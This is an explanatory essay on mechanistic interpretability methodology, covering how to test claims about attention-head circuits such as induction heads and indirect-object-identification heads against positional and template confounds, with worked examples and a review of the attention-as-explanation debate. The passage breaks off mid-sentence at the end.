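# Controls for confounds in claims about attention circuits

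## What a circuit claim says and what can imitate it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internals to work out how it arrives at those scores. Much of the field's output consists of circuit claims, which state that named components of a model, connected in a stated way, carry out a stated computation. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) claimed that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small are mainly responsible for choosing the right name to finish a certain kind of sentence. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

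A circuit claim can correctly identify heads that matter a great deal to the output but wrongly describe what they compute, and the prompts in the experiment may not distinguish the wrong description from the right one.

### The residual stream and the attention head

Each token position in a transformer has a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits for the next token.

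Layers contain attention heads and also MLPs, blocks that process each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another. A head working at position $i$, where the residual stream holds the vector $x_i$, goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, by a second matrix to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
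2. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}$. These weights are the head's attention pattern.
3. A third matrix turns each position's vector into a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the head averages the values using the weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
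4. The output projection $W_O$ converts that average into a vector of the residual stream's size, and the head adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

If a head can attend to only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the head's output is mostly a transformed copy of the information at the first token.

Queries and keys determine where a head's information comes from, while values and the output projection determine what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable, so an attention pattern shows only the first. Heads often put heavy weight on some default token when nothing in the text matches, and the value vector there tends to be small, so a high attention weight can correspond to almost no movement of information.

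Saying that a head "attends to *Mary*" can also mislead. The head attends to the vector at Mary's position, and after the first layer that vector also contains whatever earlier heads have written there. This may include information about neighbouring words, or about whether the name has occurred before.

### How position enters

The four steps don't take word order into account, except that a head can't use later tokens. Models therefore add position information explicitly, and how they do so affects which false explanations are possible.

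GPT-2 small learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding at the input. The residual stream therefore contains the token's absolute position as well as its identity, and any query, key or value can depend on that position. A head could in principle have a query that matches only "fourth position".

Newer models mostly use rotary encoding, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common strategy for standard attention. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, without adding anything to the residual stream. As EleutherAI, a research group, explained in *Rotary Embeddings* (2021), moving the query and key by the same number of tokens rotates both arrows equally, so the angle between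 them and the score stay the same. In symbols, $s_{ij} = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$, where $R$ rotates each pair by its own fixed angle, so position enters the score only through the distance $j-i$.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. In the standard setting, the fastest turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) studied how Google's Gemma 7B uses these pairs in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* They found a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token and one in the last layer that attends to the current token, regardless of what the token is. They also showed how a head can attend by position alone. Suppose every key is the same vector, and every query is that vector rotated by one token's worth. The query then aligns exactly with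 the key one token back, and the fast pairs are misaligned at every other position. They proved that a head cannot learn such a pattern without any position encoding.

Attention is positional when it depends on a token's position, whatever the token is, and symbolic when it depends on the token itself, wherever it appears. A single head can show both behaviours. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma that attends to an apostrophe only when it is the immediately preceding token, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text.

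### Two example circuits

The induction head is the best-known circuit component in language models. Given a text of the form "A B ... A", it raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. A first-layer head attends to the previous token, so at the position of B it writes information about A into the residual stream. At the second A, a second-layer head forms a query that matches keys carrying this information. The best match is at B, so the head attends there, and its values and output projection raise B's logit. The circuit combines a head that attends only by position with one that attends by content, and the second head's attention pattern alone doesn't show how it finds B.

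That account is the mechanistic definition of an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a behavioural definition that can be applied to large models, where tracing weights is much harder. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must increase the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

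The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* explains why these easily confused definitions should be kept separate. A head can meet the behavioural definition by another mechanism, such as matching a prefix longer than one token. In a model with learned position vectors, an earlier head can read the position of the first A, and the later head can then attend to the next position without matching content at B. Even in the two-layer model, the simple two-head account omits many contributing paths. The post also objects to testing on random tokens, because they remove every regularity except repetition, so a head that does something richer on ordinary text may fall back on induction in the test. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this worry. It reports heads that copy whole words or concepts rather than single tokens, and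 ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

In the second example, Wang and colleagues study indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. They measure success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

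A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does roughly this, with a group of heads for each part. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second *John*, attend to the first and signal the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it changes the name-mover heads' queries so that they attend less to *John*. The name movers attend to *Mary* and copy the name to the output. Other heads play supporting parts. Induction heads, for example, also signal the repetition in this circuit, so the same kind of head can do different jobs in different circuits.

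### Ablation and activation patching

Attention patterns alone can't establish any of this, so researchers intervene on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt, and measuring what changes. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They used averages instead, which remove what varies between prompts and keep what stays the same.

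Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model's activations are saved while it runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in" and answers *Rome*. Finally, the second prompt is run again with one activation, at one layer and position, taken from the first run. If the output moves towards *Paris*, that activation was enough to shift the answer in that context.

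### Confounds

A confound is something that varies with the proposed cause in the test data or the experiment and could produce the same result. In the John and Mary sentence, the answer's position is a confound. The sentence begins *When John and Mary*, so the answer, *Mary*, is the fourth token. Suppose a researcher tests a head on five hundred prompts from this template, changing the names each time but never their order. The answer is then always the fourth token. A head that finds the name occurring only once will attend to that token on every prompt, and so will a head that attends to the fourth token regardless of what is there. The two heads have the same attention pattern on these prompts, and if both copy what they attend to, they make the same contribution to the logit difference.

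Another five hundred prompts from the template would not help, because the problem isn't noise. One prompt with the names swapped would help. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is the second token, and the two heads attend to different tokens. A similar problem arises in a model with rotary encoding, where the rival head attends ten tokens back from the end of the prompt. In a template of fixed length, that is the same position.

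The experiment can also introduce a confound. If later components depend on a head's average output, setting that output to zero will disrupt them regardless of what the head computes.

### The ladder of claims

How much a confound matters depends on how much the researcher is claiming. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks claims on a ladder of five rungs: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Huang gives the ladder in a single line, so readers must infer what each rung requires, partly from how Huang grades an experiment on GPT-2 small. The head that always attends to token four is a useful test case because it meets the requirements of surprisingly many rungs.

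Correlation means that something about the head goes along with the behaviour, as when the head attends to *Mary* and the model answers *Mary*. The token-four head meets this standard on the fixed template. Early researchers often took such attention patterns as a guide to what a model relies on, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how later tests undermined that assumption. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning (the use of earlier text to predict later text) in large models as medium and correlational, and warned that such evidence could be confounded.

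Decodability further shows that the head's output contains the information, since a simple classifier trained on that output can recover which name is the answer. It doesn't show that any later component uses the information. The token-four head passes this test too, because it has just copied the name.

An intervention effect also shows causation, because changing the head changes the output. Huang places the GPT-2 heads at this level, after checking that their effect held on new prompts and exceeded that of comparable heads. Removing the token-four head would also hurt performance on the template, possibly by a lot.

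At the fourth rung, specific causal contribution, the effect must be specific to the task, not part of general damage to the model. Huang compared copying with arithmetic and found no stable difference for GPT-2 small. The token-four head might well do better, since it could be important for finishing these sentences and irrelevant to arithmetic.

Only a mechanistic role specifies what the head computes: which inputs it responds to, what it does with them and what it passes on. Huang suggests activation patching, analysis of how the head's behaviour depends on its input, and directional interventions as further evidence for it. The token-four head finally fails at this rung because it does not find the name that occurs once, which it was claimed to do. A circuit claim names a computation, so it belongs on this rung, and good results on the four rungs below do not settle it.

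The ladder orders claims by strength, but a claim can hold without the ones below it. For example, a head whose output hardly varies carries no decodable information about the answer, yet zeroing it can still have a large effect. Establishing several lower claims also does not establish a higher one. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined heads for which ablation selectively hurt the task, a linear classifier could recover the relevant information, and restoring the original activation repaired the damage. These results did not guarantee that the computation would transfer cleanly when the activation was moved to a different prompt and compared with matched controls, in which the same intervention is applied to similar components that are not claimed to perform the computation.

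## Listing the rival explanations before testing

Calling head H an induction head means claiming that it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. To test this claim, a researcher has to turn each part of it into a prediction that could fail, and then write down what every rival explanation predicts for the same experiment.

In the copying task that Huang gave GPT-2 small, for example, each prompt consists of four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "river candle glass horse. river candle glass". The current token is the second *glass*, its match is the first *glass*, and the match's successor, *horse*, is the right continuation.

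### From the claim to predictions

"Finds the earlier match" predicts that at the second *glass*, H puts most of its weight on *horse*, and that the weight follows *horse* when the researcher moves the first list. If the first list doesn't contain *glass*, the weight should go elsewhere. "Copies its successor" predicts that H will raise the logit of *ladder* if *ladder* replaces *horse* in the first list. If the model relies on H for copying, removing H should lower the logit of *horse* relative to other words, and should have much less effect on text without repetition.

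The claim also implies that H can't be in the first layer, because the residual stream entering that layer at *horse* holds nothing about the word before it. Three of the five heads whose ablation hurt copying most in Huang's experiment are in GPT-2's first layer. They may matter a great deal, perhaps by supplying information that later heads need, but they can't be the heads that find the match, and Huang doesn't claim that they are.

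The word "match" also needs a definition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from *gleam* to the line break after *dream*. The head matches the vowel sound and copies the line break, much as an ordinary induction head copies a word. We would expect this attention if "match" includes similar sounds, but not if it means only identical tokens.

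### The rivals

Each row of the table gives a rival explanation of H, its prediction for the copying task, and an observation that would distinguish that explanation from the claim.

| Rival | What it predicts | What would separate it from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | H attends four tokens back, whatever is there. | Add filler between the two lists. An induction head still attends to *horse*; a fixed-offset head attends to whatever is now four tokens back. |
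| Absolute position | H attends to the fourth token of the prompt. | Add filler before the first list. *Horse* moves, and the rival's target doesn't. |
| Recency | H favours nearby tokens, so the nearest candidate wins. | Put an unrelated list between the match and the end of the prompt. The rival favours a word from the nearer list. |
| First token | H attends to the start of the text. | Use prompts where the answer comes first, then put an unrelated token in front of it. |
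| Token frequency | H attends to rare words (or common ones) wherever they are. | Use each word as the successor in some prompts and as filler in others. |
| Template regularity | H attends to the word before the full stop. | Move the full stop or take it out. |
| Shared upstream driver | An earlier component detects the repetition. It steers H's attention and also raises the answer's logit by a route that bypasses H. | Replace H's output and leave the earlier component alone. Under the rival, the logit of *horse* barely changes. |
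| General damage | Removing H hurts the model at everything. | Test unrelated tasks, and remove comparable heads. Under the rival, H's removal does nothing special to copying. |

In all of Huang's prompts, the answer is the fourth token, four tokens back from the end and just before the full stop. Fixed offset, absolute position and template regularity therefore all predict the same attention pattern as the claim. One change to the prompts won't remove all three. Filler between the lists changes the offset but leaves the answer in fourth place, while filler at the front moves the answer from fourth place but keeps the offset the same.

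The same prompts also count against some other rival explanations. The nearest tokens belong to the second list, so simple recency predicts the wrong target. Huang drew the four words at random from a pool of common ones, so no word is consistently the answer. The answer also never comes first. In "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary", the first word, so a head that attends to the first token by default (an attention sink) would seem to have found the right name.

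Standard measurements can have a rival built into them as well. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for an induction score. The model reads $N$ tokens twice in a row. The $t$-th token of the second copy stands at position $N+t$, and the successor of its match stands at position $t+1$. The score is the average attention from the first of these positions to the second:

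$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} A_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

With $N = 1000$, every term measures attention to the token exactly 999 positions back, so a head that always attended there would get a perfect score. Such a head may be unlikely, but heads that attend a few tokens back are common, so the problem is real for short prompts. Computing the score for several values of $N$ would reveal heads that always attend the same distance back.

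Regularities in the data can be harder to notice. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines the data that researchers use to grade machine-written explanations of model components. It looks at shortcuts that ignore the explanation, including one that uses only the order of the text samples and one that favours the centre of the sample.

Luger and colleagues describe a clear case of an earlier head changing where a later one attends. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from *Ivory*, in "Ivory Coast", to the word *a* in "we've had a real laugh". No rule about tokens explains this. They found that an earlier head had attended from *a* to *chikumbuso*, the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at *a*. The later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with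 "Zambia", its attention to *a* fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

Ablating heads can do a lot of general damage to a model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much models gain from seeing a block of text a second time. In the open model GPT-Neo, ablating a random set of heads from the same layers as the set under study destroyed as much as 97.1% of that gain. A similar drop after ablating the chosen heads would have been very weak evidence that those heads in particular do the copying.

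### What counts as evidence

Suppose $C$ is the claim, $R$ is a rival and $O$ is an observation. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the observation:

$$\frac{P(C \mid O)}{P(R \mid O)} = \frac{P(O \mid C)}{P(O \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

The observation changes the odds of $C$ over $R$ only through the fraction $P(O \mid C)/P(O \mid R)$. On Huang's template, an ideal induction head and an ideal fixed-offset head both attend to *horse* every time, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many prompts the researcher adds. Suppose the researcher adds filler between the lists, and a somewhat noisy induction head would attend to *horse* on 90% of these prompts and a fixed-offset head on 5%. A single prompt on which H attends to *horse* would then multiply the odds by 18.

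An observation that the claim and all its listed rivals predict can't favour the claim over those rivals, but it may still exclude something else, such as H being inactive on this task.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

The researcher should also decide which results will count for or against the claim before seeing any of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing each one with a 5% false-positive rate could produce about seven passes by chance, and every extra metric or prompt set adds more chances for a false positive. Afterwards, it's easy to find a reason to prefer the combination that worked, or to weaken the claim until it fits, so that "H finds the match" becomes "H contributes to copying". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting numerical thresholds before the analysis prevents this, because a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and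 nobody can quietly reduce it to a weaker one.

For the filler test, a researcher could use 200 new prompts with the lists at varying distances and record which token H gives its largest weight. The researcher would reject the fixed-offset rival if that token is the successor on at least 80% of prompts, and reject the claim if it is the token four back on at least 80%. Any other result would leave the question undecided. The test wouldn't count if the model itself gives the right word on fewer than half of the prompts, because there would be too little copying to explain. The percentages are arbitrary, but writing them down first prevents the researcher from tuning them to the result.

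*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) keeps a ledger of this kind for a study of which rules survive a model's training. It marks each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention turned out to be invalid, and it is never later changed to a pass or a failure. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), which studies the geometry of representations in Google's Gemma, bases each verdict on where a confidence interval falls relative to the smallest effect that would matter. Both approaches allow exploratory analyses afterwards. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* also reports such analyses and labels them as post hoc.

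In Huang's experiment, removing the five chosen heads hurt copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139 nats (units of log-probability). Random sets of five heads produced a difference at least as large about 8% of the time. Because that is close to the conventional 5% threshold, a researcher might be tempted to keep adding prompts until the figure fell below it. Huang instead committed to a single larger run with 500 examples. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and random heads matched it about 27% of the time.

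Fixing a rule in advance doesn't correct a badly designed test. A study that preregistered everything but used only Huang's original template still couldn't distinguish an induction head from a fixed-offset one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about what causes a model's behaviour needs clear criteria of success and failure, a stable causal unit, and intervention effects that the researcher can predict. It argues that many current mechanistic interpretations don't meet this standard.

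### The attention-as-explanation debate

Six of the eight rival explanations are about where H attends. On well-chosen prompts, H's attention pattern can rule out some of them, but it doesn't show what H writes.

Researchers argued over a broader version of this question in 2019. Their experiments mostly used BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer that took a weighted average of the network's hidden states before the prediction. People commonly displayed the attention weights as a heatmap over the words and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

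Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that practice in three ways. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention and gradients had an average $\tau$ of 0.37. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. The other two measures generally agreed with each other much more than either did with attention.

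"Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, keeping everything else fixed, and recorded how much the prediction changed. The change was often very small, even when most of the original weight was on one word.

*Attention is not Explanation* searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's own while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, within 0.01 for classification. In one negative review, the model had attended mainly to *waste*, but weights concentrated on *was* gave effectively the same prediction. For many examples, the search found weights nearly as different from the original as the measure allows. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, where a few words strongly indicate the disease and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

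Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their searches for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and found new ones separately for each example, without requiring a trained model to produce them. The tasks also made the search easy, since a film review has about 179 tokens and the model reduces them all to one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own.

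- They fixed the attention weights to be equal for all words and trained the model again. On AG News, a set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960. On such a dataset nobody can learn much by manipulating attention, or as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task the score dropped from 0.775 to 0.706.
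- They trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention varies anyway. It was fairly stable on short film-review sentences. For patients without diabetes it varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.
- They gave the trained weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On IMDb this network scored 0.905 with them, against 0.863 with equal weights and 0.888 when it learned its own.
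- They trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked on all four datasets they tried, though the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's searches. As a guide for the simpler network, the attention from such models was usually much worse, scoring 0.700 on IMDb.

Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention isn't arbitrary, but they also confirmed that a trained model can reach similar predictions with quite different attention. They said this should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in an attention pattern. It is less clear how widely the second finding holds. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training method on question answering and inference between sentences and did not produce different attention, although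 a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that the dispute had defined "explanation" narrowly, as identifying the input words most responsible for a prediction, and that other methods exist for exactly that purpose. A circuit claim is instead about the computation that a component carries out. One of Jain and Wallace's observations still applies, though. Attention agreed much better with the other measures when the network processed each word separately before averaging. They suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states were the problem, because each can contain information from the whole text. The same is true of the residual stream in a transformer after its first layer.

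### Different patterns for the same task

A later result, partly a proof, concerns transformers directly. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied Dyck languages, which are sets of strings of correctly nested brackets, with a limit on how deep the nesting goes. Right after "[", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the last one still open. The obvious solution is to keep track of open brackets in a stack, and earlier researchers had found heads that attend to the last open bracket, which looks as if the model is using one.

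Wen and colleagues asked which attention patterns could solve the task at all. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Under mild conditions, such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if matched brackets cancel out in the second layer. In terms of the scores $s$ and values $v$ of a head, ignoring a component that a later normalisation step removes,

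$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\, v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\, v_{\text{close}} = 0.$$

Inserting more copies of a matched pair of brackets into a string doesn't change the right continuation. But if each pair left any remainder, the remainders would add up until they drowned out the information about which bracket is still open.

This condition allows many different attention patterns, because the values can compensate for the attention scores. At the extreme, the head attends equally to every token, and each closing bracket's value is the negative of its matching opening bracket's. Matched pairs then cancel in the sum, and the MLP computes which bracket to close from the unclosed ones that remain. Wen and colleagues proved that a model with uniform attention can generate the language at any length, even though its attention pattern contains no information about the brackets.

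They also trained small models with two layers and one head per layer, all of which reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' second-layer attention patterns on one test string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. With one particular restricted first layer, the average difference fell to 0.24.

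These models were tiny and did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so some of the variety may come from different imperfect shortcuts rather than different correct methods. Wen and colleagues also allow that readable patterns can emerge. The uniform-attention proof doesn't depend on either point, and it means that the lack of a stack-like pattern is no evidence that a model can't track brackets.

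The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a similar gap in a toy model that looks up the bit at a given memory address. Changing that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for any other bit. Yet for most addresses, the final query's attention barely concentrated on the right cell. Activation patching showed that the bit's value moved towards the output across the layers.

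Later researchers still use attention patterns to form hypotheses but test them with interventions, an approach that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recommends in its review of the debate. The comparisons with uniform attention and with other random seeds are still useful, since the first shows whether a task needs the pattern and the second shows how much the pattern varies when the task stays the same.

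### A head with more than one behaviour

An account of an attention head that is correct for one task may not hold for others. Earlier work at Anthropic found a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps compute the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one, with help from other heads that count characters. Luger and colleagues studied the same head on a broad sample of text and found two more behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits *1776* into *1* and *776*, and the head attends from *776* back to *1*. It also connects the parts of long words, attending from *ability* to *interpret* in *interpretability*.

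The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours, which together accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. They treat the clusters as a hint, because a method that displays the largest differences between activations can pick out differences that don't affect attention. A more direct test, which they had not run, would be to split the head into three, one for each behaviour, and check that the three together reproduce the original.

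The examples suggested that the head's behaviour for years covered 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues put each year into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of which features drove them on individual examples had revealed that limit.

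## Building prompts in which position and content disagree

The usual test for induction heads is the prefix-matching score, which is the induction score defined earlier. It measures a head's average attention from each token in the second copy of a random block to the token that followed its match in the first copy. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) sets the block length $L$ to 50 tokens, following the software library TransformerLens.

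For the $t$-th token of the second copy, the distance back to the target is $(L+t)-(t+1) = L-1$, whatever $t$ is. With $L = 50$, the token at position 60 should attend to position 11 and the token at position 85 to position 36, both 49 tokens back. A head that always attends 49 tokens back therefore scores 1.0 without matching any tokens.

Averaging over more random blocks of the same length doesn't change this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses 30 sequences with 50-token blocks and adds a copying score. A fixed-offset head that copies what it attends to would pass both tests, because the token 49 positions back is always the correct next token. The confound matters little in that study, which uses the scores to argue that certain heads are *not* induction heads, because a low score is evidence against both matching and a fixed 49-token offset. It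 becomes a problem when a high score is the evidence for a claim.

### Changing the distance

Putting a random number of filler tokens, $p$, in front of the first copy does not solve this problem. The query is then at position $p+L+t$ and its target at $p+t+1$, so the distance is still $L-1$ and the fixed-offset head still scores 1.0.

The prefix does break rules based on absolute position, such as "attend to the eleventh token". Even without the prefix, though, a head following that rule scores only 0.02 on a repeated block, because position 11 is the target for just one of the 50 queries. The prefix matters more in prompts with a single query, like Huang's copying task, where the answer is always the fourth token.

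To change the distance, the researcher has to change $L$. Suppose each length from 20 to 80 appears equally often. There are 61 lengths, and the answer is 49 tokens back for only one of them, so the fixed-offset head's score falls from 1.0 to 1/61, or about 0.016. Spreading attention over many offsets doesn't help the head either. If it puts weight $w_d$ on the token $d$ back, its average score is

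$$\frac{1}{61} \sum_{L=20}^{80} w_{L-1} \;\le\; \frac{1}{61},$$

because the weights can't sum to more than one. An induction head should score well at every length, though perhaps less well at long distances.

Going through the lengths in turn is better than drawing them at random, because 30 random draws have about a 61% chance of never including 50, and without it the test can't reveal the 49-token offset. Plotting the score against $L$ is also more informative than the overall average, because a fixed-offset head produces a single spike. The block should appear only twice, because if a 25-token block appears three times, a correct successor again lies 49 tokens back from every token of the third copy.

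These controls don't rule out one positional strategy. Within any single prompt, every token still recurs at the same distance, so a model could in principle work out the block's length from the text and attend back by that amount. Ruling this out requires prompts in which different pairs recur at different distances.

### Changing position and distance separately

If the query is at position $q$ and the answer is at position $k$, the distance between them is $d = q - k$, so a researcher who fixes one of these three values can't vary the other two independently.

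*Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), a study of methods for compressing a model's stored keys and values, had a similar problem because padding in front of its prompts moved all the records together. Its second design put 126 spacer tokens in the body of every prompt and varied their distribution around the target, so the target moved while the prompt's length and the query's position stayed the same. This rules out prompt length as an explanation, although $k$ and $d$ now change together. The study also tokenized every finished prompt again to check the gap lengths. This check is worth copying because joining two pieces of text can change how they split into tokens.

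A task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows why the two changes should also be unequal. A trigger token appears twice in a sequence of irrelevant tokens, and the model has to output the token that followed the trigger's first appearance. Let $\ell_1$ be the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, and $\ell_2$ the number between the trigger–answer pair and the second trigger. The query, which is the second trigger, is at position $T = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + 3$, and the answer is at position $\ell_1 + 2$.

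In the training data, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are always equal, so the answer is at position $(T+1)/2$. A model can get every training example right by attending to the halfway point, even though the distance to the answer varies. The table shows where a halfway head would attend in five prompts, along with a head that attends to position 12 and one that attends 11 tokens back.

| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | Answer's position | Position-12 head | 11-back head | Halfway head |
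|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| 10 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| 16 | 16 | 18 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| 16 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 20 | 16 |

All three positional heads attend to the answer in the first prompt, and each does so again in one of the next three. They all miss it only in the last prompt, where the researcher has lengthened both stretches by different amounts. An induction head attends to the answer in every prompt.

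### Conflict prompts

Changing the distance makes a positional head score badly, but a head can also score badly for other reasons, for example because it is inactive on unusual prompts. A conflict prompt avoids this ambiguity by giving the positional and content explanations different targets. The true match is at a new distance, and an unrelated token, the decoy, is where the answer usually is.

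Suppose the suspected offset is 49 tokens and the prompt ends in *glass*. The researcher puts "glass horse" earlier in the text, with *horse* 30 tokens back, and puts *ladder* 49 tokens back, after a word other than *glass*. An induction head attends to *horse* and raises its logit, whereas a fixed-offset head that copies does the same for *ladder*. If the head attends to neither, the researcher can conclude only that neither account describes it on this prompt. Swapping *horse* and *ladder* in half of the prompts cancels any preference for one of the words. Swapping the order of names in sentences about people creates a similar conflict, as can swapping whole blocks of text.

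In that example, the true match is also nearer than the decoy, so a head that attends more to recent tokens would pass the test. Half of the prompts should therefore put the match further away, with *horse* perhaps 70 tokens back.

Real induction heads can prefer recent tokens too. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* examined a two-layer model without MLPs, using prompts of the form "A B ... A C ... A". B and C each follow an earlier A, so both are valid predictions. The first pair stayed in place while the second moved through seven positions, with 2,000 random samples per position. When the second pair was far from the end, the model gave B and C about the same probability. When the second pair's A was within four tokens of the end, C's probability rose markedly and B's hardly changed. The induction head's attention to C also rose as C moved closer to the end. A matching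 head can therefore be sensitive to distance, and a researcher who saw only its preference for C in the closest prompts might mistake it for a recency head.

Content-based and position-based copying fail on different inputs, which gives another way to tell them apart. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) predicts that content-based copying will do poorly when short sequences of tokens recur often, because a match no longer identifies one place, and that position-based copying will do poorly on segments longer than those in training. In the study, models trained on copied segments of up to 20 tokens were tested on segments of up to 50. Models whose training data had less repetition did better on the longer segments and worse on highly repetitive text, as one would expect if they relied more on content. These results are for whole models, so they can suggest a mechanism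 but can't show that a particular head implements it.

### Where the risk is real

A large language model is unlikely to have a head that attends exactly 49 tokens back, because ordinary text rarely repeats at exactly that distance. The confound is more serious for short distances, small models trained on regularly spaced data, and templates.

Heads with short fixed offsets exist. The post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes one in the first layer of a two-layer model. With only the position vectors as input, the head puts about 0.59 of its attention two tokens back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 three tokens back. With token embeddings included, the peak is broader. A repeated block of three tokens would put the induction target two tokens back, the same offset this head favors.

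Blocks can become that short when the model can read only a few tokens at once. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with limits as low as four tokens, and they shortened the block to half the limit where necessary. With a four-token limit, the block has two tokens and the target is one token back, so any previous-token head would get a high score. No false positive appeared, since they found no induction heads in models limited to 16 tokens or fewer.

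For models trained on regular spacing, Kawata and colleagues proved when a positional shortcut wins. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with spacing $\ell$, the result depends on

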